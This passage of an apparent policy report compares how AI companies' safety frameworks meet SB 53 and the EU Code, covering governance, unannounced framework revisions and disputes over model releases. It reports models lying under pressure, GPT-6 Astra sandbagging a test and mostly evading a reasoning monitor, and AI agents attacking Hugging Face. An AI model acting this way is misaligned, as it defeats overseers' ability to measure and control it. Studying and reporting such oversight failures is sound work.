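None of these rules would automatically require a specific safeguard, probably partly because nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would resist control. The lack of a reliable test explains less of the difference between the companies, since they could all have used the same imperfect tests.

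### Who decides and who checks

SB 53 also requires a framework to describe internal governance, third-party assessment and risks from the company's own use of its models. Describing these depends much less on unsolved science than setting a threshold for loss of control does. For example, a company knows who approves its releases and can easily name that person.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Outside review | Models in internal use |
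| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Required for some Risk Reports; a third party also checks procedures about once a year | Covered if they pose significantly greater risks than models already reported on |
| OpenAI (Frontier Governance Framework) | Not named | Outside experts "may" contribute | Covered "in some cases", for risks of models circumventing oversight |
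| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Involves outside experts "as needed" | High-risk uses need approval once a model reaches a threshold for misalignment or automated research |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Involves outside experts "where appropriate" | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" |

Of the other three companies in the table, only Meta specifies which officials approve a release. One passage of its framework lets either official approve a model, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The document OpenAI wrote for the law refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, which wasn't written for the law, for more detail on who governs deployment.

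Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The review is required only if a model covered by the report has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps govern the company) decides whether the public version leaves out that much. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

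Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually concrete. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example, if normal progress amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubled progress is an 81-fold gain, because two years' growth happens in one. The second test still requires Anthropic to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help.

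Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the risk. It considers background checks and access limits enough protection against employees misusing a model, for example to plan a cyberattack, so it requires no extra safeguards for that risk. But once a model reaches one of the company's misalignment or research thresholds, staff need approval to use it for sensitive work, such as building security systems or automating AI research.

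### Two documents, one of them binding

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says on its commitments page that the new framework addresses SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy it has followed since 2023 "remains our voluntary safety policy".

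OpenAI did something similar five months later, when it designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own approach to severe risks. Before that, as Ball pointed out, SB 53 had turned OpenAI's existing policy into a legal duty. The new document appears to have made much of that policy voluntary again.

The binding side of OpenAI's commitments includes:

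- testing covered models against the risk tiers before release;
- withholding a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level;
- recording why it considers the risk acceptable, and when that reasoning would stop holding;
- having a plan for safety incidents;
- reviewing the framework every year and publishing material changes within 30 days.

Anthropic's compliance framework describes tiers for each risk, the company's approach to safeguards, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. Its voluntary policy covers Risk Reports, detailed plans for each threshold and rules on outside review. SB 53 has some related requirements, such as risk summaries in transparency reports, but none as extensive as a Risk Report.

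Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that this arrangement defeats the purpose of the law. She describes Anthropic's compliance framework as significantly thinner than the policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. She warned in spring 2026 that other developers would copy Anthropic, and OpenAI published its own compliance document soon afterwards.

Her criticism largely fits OpenAI too. The second and third biological tiers in its new framework repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of the Preparedness Framework that METR quotes. Under the older policy, a model at the High level needs robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The new framework replaces these requirements with OpenAI's general rule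 about acceptable risk.

The companies give reasonable grounds for having two documents. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important, so it handles legal requirements elsewhere rather than have the policy "address every obligation we face". The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI (2026) similarly says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices the law doesn't require. The framework also applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model, whereas the legal duties depend on it.

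Legal documents also have to cover topics that the companies' own policies leave out. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which have no thresholds in its current policy. OpenAI's covers manipulation, which wasn't among the risks METR listed for the Preparedness Framework. These binding documents are therefore broader, even if they commit the companies to less on each risk.

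But these reasons explain only why a company would want a second document, not why that document should have weaker consequences. OpenAI could have copied the required safeguards along with the thresholds. A company can promise specific safeguards even in a field that changes quickly, because SB 53 lets it change its framework at any time as long as it publishes and justifies material changes. Limiting legal exposure is a more convincing explanation for the difference, although neither company has given it as a reason.

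It is unclear how far having two separate frameworks protects the companies. OpenAI states that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and California might argue that the legal document includes the sections it cross-references. No court seems to have decided what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

In Europe, the public text may also be only part of what binds the company. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework written for the Code. METR's published example of such a framework includes the safeguards required at each tier and an estimate of when models may reach higher tiers, both of which are missing from OpenAI's public text. If OpenAI has followed the Code, the AI Office should have both. Gallagher's criticism is therefore stronger for California, which enforces the published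 framework itself.

Google DeepMind and Meta seem to use one document for both purposes. Google DeepMind's document doesn't mention a particular law, while Meta's includes several things SB 53 requires, such as summaries of internal-use risks for authorities and explanations of redactions. Using one document makes their frameworks more directly enforceable than Anthropic's voluntary policy, but they also contain more phrases such as "as appropriate", which would make a violation harder to prove.

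### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each score, they give the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

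Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Best practice across all 12 | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
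| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, limited technical capacity is a poor explanation for weak governance, and cost is not much better for the largest companies, which could easily afford a senior risk officer. Yet only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and the median score for having one was zero. Seven of the 12 frameworks also scored zero on internal audit.

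Nearly all the companies shared other weaknesses. Most had almost no process for finding dangers that weren't already on their lists. None scored above 25 percent for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Because these weaknesses were so widespread, they explain little about why the companies comply differently.

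The criteria require much more than SB 53 does, so a score of 34 percent doesn't mean that Anthropic was breaking the law, or would have been once SB 53 took effect. They come from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. Stelling and colleagues note that scoring involves judgment, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not whether the commitments were good or companies kept them. The ranking is therefore more useful for finding what a document leaves out than for comparing how safely two companies behave.

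The scores also describe documents from before December 2025, and four of the six companies compared here have changed theirs since. Anthropic rewrote its policy, replacing version 2.2 with version 3 (now 3.4), and dropped a promise to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Google DeepMind has added lower thresholds and a description of its internal governance. Meta has added loss of control as a risk and now counts a model as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. The earlier test, in a copy of Meta's version 1.1, was harder to meet because the model had to "uniquely enable" one.

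Because OpenAI has added a compliance framework, anyone repeating the study would also have to choose which of its documents to score. The same is true of Anthropic, which ranked first for a policy it now describes as voluntary. Its compliance framework might not score as well.

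## How companies revise their frameworks and report the changes

Companies revise their safety frameworks often. By September 2026, Anthropic had published nine numbered versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI had published five versions of its framework, including two drafts. Most companies describe each revision in a changelog or blog post, but they leave out much of what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured these omissions and found that companies were less open about the promises they weakened than about those they strengthened. This pattern matters for explaining why companies comply differently, because careless omissions shouldn't hide weakened promises more often than strengthened ones. However, the evidence for the pattern is weaker than Zhu's main figures suggest.

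### What the rules require

SB 53 and the Code of Practice both require companies to explain revisions to their frameworks, but in different ways. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the Code's safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

| | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A "material modification", which the law doesn't define | Any update |
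| What the company writes | A justification | A changelog "describing how and why" the framework changed |
| Who must receive it | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company approves the update |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be failing |

Starting in 2027, New York will require the same justification within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

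Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a list of every change. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing the new text and a paragraph of reasons. Signatories of the Code don't have to publish their changelogs, and the AI Office may have a more complete version than the public does. An incomplete public changelog is therefore weak evidence that a company broke the Code.

### How Zhu measured the gaps

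Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public frameworks of twelve developers. The collection has 43 files, including some that companies replaced without changing the version number. In one such replacement, in March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them.

Seven of the companies had published more than one version of their framework. Zhu compared twelve of their revisions and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. A commitment is any statement of what the company will do, from "must" down to "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, but renumbering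 a section isn't.

Zhu then asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision. A change is "announced" if the reader would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is "partially announced" if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is "silent". This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

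- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft made 21 material changes in its February 2026 framework revision. It announced 3, partially announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. Its strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is 18/21, or 0.86. Its lenient rate, which counts only the changes it did not announce at all, is 13/21, or 0.62.

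Microsoft published a log with six entries, the last of which is "Other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Another reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had previously promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Zhu counts this change as partially announced, because Microsoft didn't state in the entry that the reviews would become less frequent. The new schedule is the minimum under SB 53 and the Code, which require only a yearly review.

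### What companies left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes. Companies did not announce 118 of them (30 percent) and only partially announced another 134 (34 percent). The strict reading counts both groups as silent, for a total of 252 (64 percent), while the lenient reading counts only the first.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
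| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, beta to 2 (April 2025) | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to the February 2026 version | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
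| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company, 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

These percentages depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a changelog describes changes by theme, splitting one commitment into three raises the count of silent changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

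Longer accounts weren't clearly better at reporting changes. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 but left 58 of the 86 changes unreported on the strict reading. The rate of unreported changes was 61 percent for lists and 70 percent for prose, but with eight revisions, a gap that size could easily be chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates of unreported changes. That relationship nearly disappears once the number of items is divided by the number of changes, so it is weak support for Zhu's view that itemizing helps.

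Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit. It has published them for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the redline for one revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision fully announced only three.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed a promise to pause that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces to the policy's first version. Anthropic was open about this change, the most controversial in the new version, and its announcement explained at length why it was loosening such promises. But the announcement didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance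 framework.

Revisions to that compliance framework are harder to check. Anthropic lists the changes between the document's four versions but has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it. For version 1.1, in March 2026, it wrote that it had revised the tiers for all four kinds of risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry gives a reason, as SB 53 requires, but doesn't show whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

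xAI published no account for any of its four revisions, which together contained 88 material changes. Zhu leaves these out of the silent revision rate because there was no account to compare them with. The measure therefore gives Microsoft a bad score for a poor changelog and gives xAI no score for having none. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64 to 71 percent.

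xAI's latest revision looks like a breach of SB 53. xAI (2025) stated in its December 2025 framework that the document complied with the law. xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June with a version that contains no changelog or justification. Zhu found 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Among other things, xAI dropped its 50 percent limit on lying in the MASK test. xAI could have published a justification somewhere Zhu didn't find it, or could argue that none of the changes was material, but the second argument would be hard to make. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all published some account of their 2026 revisions, so this is a clear difference between companies under the same law.

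### Do the omissions favor the companies?

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a document or section where it may bind less. The figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If new commitments are included, the 230 changes make up 48 percent of the total, although a new commitment can be worded so that the company only "may" do something. The 230 also include changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without these mixed changes, the share falls from 75 to 70 percent.

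Some additions bring companies' frameworks closer to the Code's list of risks. Microsoft added harmful manipulation in February 2026 but is still researching how to test for it. Anthropic added tiers for it to its compliance framework in March, and xAI covers it in its June framework.

On the strict reading, companies were silent on 70 percent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). For example, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds had applied when AI sped up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 removed the number and replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates". In its announcement, Google DeepMind described its thresholds as "sharpened".

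Zhu thinks structural secrecy explains why companies announce so many changes only partially, because the people who write a changelog remember the themes of a revision but lose track of individual promises. Structural secrecy doesn't explain why they would leave out weakenings more often than other changes, but decoupling does, since a company that displays rules for outsiders would advertise what it adds and keep quiet about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new safeguards.

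The difference nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where companies were silent about 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. They mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were less likely to be clear about the direction when they had weakened something. The unclear wording could be evasive, like Microsoft's "adjusting". But the difference then depends on whether changes were classified as announced or partially announced, which is the least reliable part of the coding.

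Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed much of it, but no other person coded the changes independently. As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less well on whether companies had announced them, with scores of 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Zhu's rechecking lowered the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent.

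Much of the difference also comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced 11 of its 17 strengthenings but none of its 23 weakenings. Without Google DeepMind, 65 percent of the weakenings and 59 percent of the strengthenings in Zhu's counts were not fully announced, a gap of 6 points instead of 18. Weakenings were still silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those revisions contained only two to four strengthenings.

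Companies also announced some of their least flattering changes. Meta reported in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high risk level. OpenAI disclosed that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. These changes may have been too conspicuous to leave out, but they are evidence that companies don't simply hide whatever looks bad.

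Decoupling also concerns what companies do, whereas Zhu only compared documents with descriptions of those documents. Commercial strategy would explain the pattern just as well. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had been weakened without explanation, but they point out that a company may also have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, or changed what it publishes without changing what it does. Google DeepMind's record is hard to explain as random omissions, but the evidence for the industry as a whole is weak.

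### Before and after SB 53

The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five published afterwards. Because the two groups are tiny and contain different companies, the increase doesn't show that the law made companies less open. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

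The later group also includes revisions that SB 53 may not have covered, such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy. It is unclear whether Naver has a model large enough to fall under the law. Even where SB 53 did apply, companies could meet its requirement to give reasons for their changes without listing more changes.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser, in a form that readers can check against the text, such as a redline. The AI Office receives every update from signatories of the Code, so it could already compare the versions itself.

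Such lists would become more useful once outsiders start auditing companies against their frameworks, because an auditor who sees only the current framework would take it as the starting point, even if earlier revisions had weakened it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will require independent safety audits under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

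A redline marks every edit, however minor, so it may not be obvious which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a promise. Zhu found that Anthropic's redline and summaries for version 3.1 didn't state whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened its promises. If a law required companies to list only material changes, they would decide what counts as material, as they already do under SB 53, unless the law defined the term.

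A simpler rule would require companies to keep every old version online. Anyone can make a redline from two public documents, and Zhu's study was possible largely because the old versions survived on company websites or in the Internet Archive. The rule would help most with Anthropic's compliance framework, because readers have the list of changes but not the earlier texts.

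## Applying the framework to a new model

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. For each new model, the company is the first to decide what its framework requires, usually by the day of release. In four public disputes between August 2025 and September 2026, the company involved chose an interpretation that allowed the release. No regulator or court seems to have ruled on any of the four by early December 2026. But companies sometimes interpret their rules strictly, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra.

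### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50 percent limit

Under xAI's August 2025 framework, the company could deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK. This test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

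About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, according to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI wrote that the score raised no serious concerns because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also said the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking.

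Critics replied that the limit had no exceptions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the rule didn't depend on a model's capabilities or purpose. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a coding agent than with a chatbot. xAI also weakened its own defense by stating in the model's card that it ran its usual tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot.

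This is the clearest breach of the four, but it is poor evidence that the model was dangerous. The AI Lab Watch post calls the limit nearly meaningless, because a tendency to lie under pressure has little to do with whether a model would pursue goals of its own. If xAI agreed, it could have changed the limit before releasing the model. Instead it repeated the limit in its SB 53 framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and dropped it only in June 2026. SB 53 wasn't yet in force when Grok Code Fast 1 came out, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

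### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then still binding under SB 53, required safeguards for any model rated "High" for cyber capability. Some of these safeguards prevent people from misusing the model. Others guard against the model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that its protections included safety training, automated monitoring and a program that reserved advanced capabilities for trusted users. The Midas Project said OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment.

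OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had found no such autonomy based on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, though it admitted it had no definitive test. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's system card.

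Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

Even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI resolved it in its own favor in the document that accompanied the release, when it could have amended the framework first, as SB 53 allows. It also handled uncertainty inconsistently. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI says it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity but applied the rating as a precaution. It also lacked definitive evidence about autonomy, but assumed that the model fell short. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards.

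California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty seems to have followed. The dispute is unlikely to recur in the same form because the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI adopted for SB 53 in May, doesn't tie any particular misalignment safeguard to a cyber rating.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode or a model

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind commits to assess the risks of a new frontier model at its first release. It must also assess a later version if the update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends more computing power on hard questions. The upgraded mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

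The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the mode was safe to launch. A week later, Google released a new model with its own documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

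Google's first answer doesn't settle the matter even if it was accurate, because the rule also covers later versions of an existing model. Such a large jump in a score would be hard to call immaterial, and someone seeking dangerous help benefits from the improvement whether it comes from a new model or from more computing power. Google had also evaluated an earlier version of the mode separately, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

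But abstract puzzles are a poor measure of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The rule the Midas Project cites also requires Google to run an evaluation, not to publish it, so the additional tests may have been enough. SB 53 separately requires a transparency report when a new model comes out. If Gallagher's inference is right, Google probably missed that deadline by a week. Google doesn't seem to have confirmed which model Deep Think was using, and no public enforcement has followed.

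### GPT-6 Astra and the missing loss-of-control assessment

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from three risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses its risk tiers in these estimates "where appropriate and practicable". It also says it publishes details of the assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model.

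OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Eleven days later the Midas Project accused it of at least three violations of SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In the system cards for Astra and two earlier releases, the GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-5.6, OpenAI had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, and hadn't placed them in any of the new framework's tiers. The company said it was confident that it complied. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements.

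For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the omission mostly concerns labels. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber and "High" for biology, which closely match the new framework's third cyber tier and second biological tier. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, so it couldn't have assigned one.

The complaint about loss of control is more serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of the evidence for an assessment but doesn't assign a tier. To reach the second tier, a model must be able to evade detection reliably under several kinds of testing. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. The monitor caught none on a coding test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra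 underperforming on purpose.

Other results support the opposite conclusion. When Astra secretly worked on math problems during a coding job, a monitor that also had access to its actions always detected it. Experts could disagree about the right tier, but OpenAI didn't publish its own answer.

The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" might excuse OpenAI for not assigning a tier, especially since OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, but it is a weaker excuse for having no assessment. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary if it assessed this risk for Astra, and if it didn't assess the risk, it departed from its own framework. OpenAI could argue that the card's long sections on alignment and monitoring are the summary. Those sections explain why OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra, but they don't appear to estimate how severe or probable the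 harm would be. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published five months earlier under the same law, has a separate section on loss of control.

By 29 September OpenAI had updated Astra's card several times, but its change log doesn't mention adding tiers. In November the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over a different matter, an attack by the company's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

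### Which disputes turn on the wording

Only the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is mainly about ambiguous text, and the critics deny that the text was ambiguous. xAI's limit was a specific number. Google's rule contains a vague word, "material", but that dispute is mainly factual, about which model Deep Think was running on and what Google tested. In Astra's case, the vague wording explains the tiers better than it explains the missing assessment.

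In all four disputes, the company read its rules in a way that favored release, which honest confusion alone wouldn't predict. But The Midas Project publicized all four, and a watchdog has no reason to complain when a company reads its rules strictly, so these cases can't show how often companies read their rules in favor of release.

### Strict readings

OpenAI's treatment of Astra before its release is the best example of a strict reading. On 7 August 2026, the company announced it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a pause in work on the model, and *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (Park) also reports that OpenAI slowed its research. According to the system card, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards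 until that work complied. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even for internal use, and OpenAI applied that rule before it was sure Astra had reached that level.

The delay was probably short, since Astra came out 27 days after the announcement. OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack in July. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought that on a plain reading the models in that attack had already reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about this for *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI later said that Astra wasn't involved in the attack, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

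OpenAI also restricted what most customers can do with Astra. In its tests, the standard version completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a security flaw is usable), while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 percent. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google have similar programs for their strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic's program is weaker evidence of a strict reading, because its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a cyber threshold. Anthropic may have been applying its compliance framework, or it may have restricted access without a rule requiring it.

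These stricter decisions all concern cyberattacks, whereas the disputes over Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra concern models that might deceive people or escape their control. Companies have much better tests for hacking ability than for loss of control. A company can also keep selling a model while limiting its hacking abilities to vetted customers, but it has no similar way to sell a model it can't reliably control.

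### Scoring a refusal

The companies also make choices in testing that can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. One is how to score a refusal, which OpenAI counts as a success. The table shows how this affected Astra's scores on the four tests OpenAI uses for its High biological threshold.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as failures | Refusals counted as successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
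| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals and partial answers as successes changed the result only on the third test. That test has 60 questions, so Astra answered 38 correctly, and the refusals and partial answers added 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for OpenAI, leaves refusals out of its scores. Without those 16 questions, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, which is also above the threshold. Astra would probably have received the High rating anyway, because it passed two other tests under any scoring method.

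OpenAI's method makes models harder to compare. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its scores jumped even if its knowledge hadn't changed much. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz thinks the few large gains probably come from the adjustment, and OpenAI mostly agrees.

Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids much of this problem. OpenAI did this in the harder tests for its Critical biological threshold, and neither version of Astra crossed that threshold. xAI says it removed safeguards for its capability tests of Grok Code Fast 1 and calls this standard practice. It doesn't say whether it also removed the refusals it had trained into the model or only switched off filters and instructions.

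### When to retest, and how hard to try

Google's retesting rule depends on how much a model has improved. OpenAI runs a full set of tests before deploying a model and may run lighter ones when it updates the model or suspects that the risk has changed. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to update the Model Report it writes for regulators. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The last exception could apply often at a company that releases models frequently.

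OpenAI also skipped the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High-level tests. When OpenAI launched "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by Astra, it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card. Google could have done something similar for the Deep Think upgrade. xAI ran its weapons and cyber tests for Grok Code Fast 1 on a version close to the final one, so the tests would not have measured any late change in the model's abilities.

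Results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. To see whether Astra could attack well-protected software, OpenAI gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents at a very high reasoning setting. Experts supervised but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had broken into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to break into the official release.

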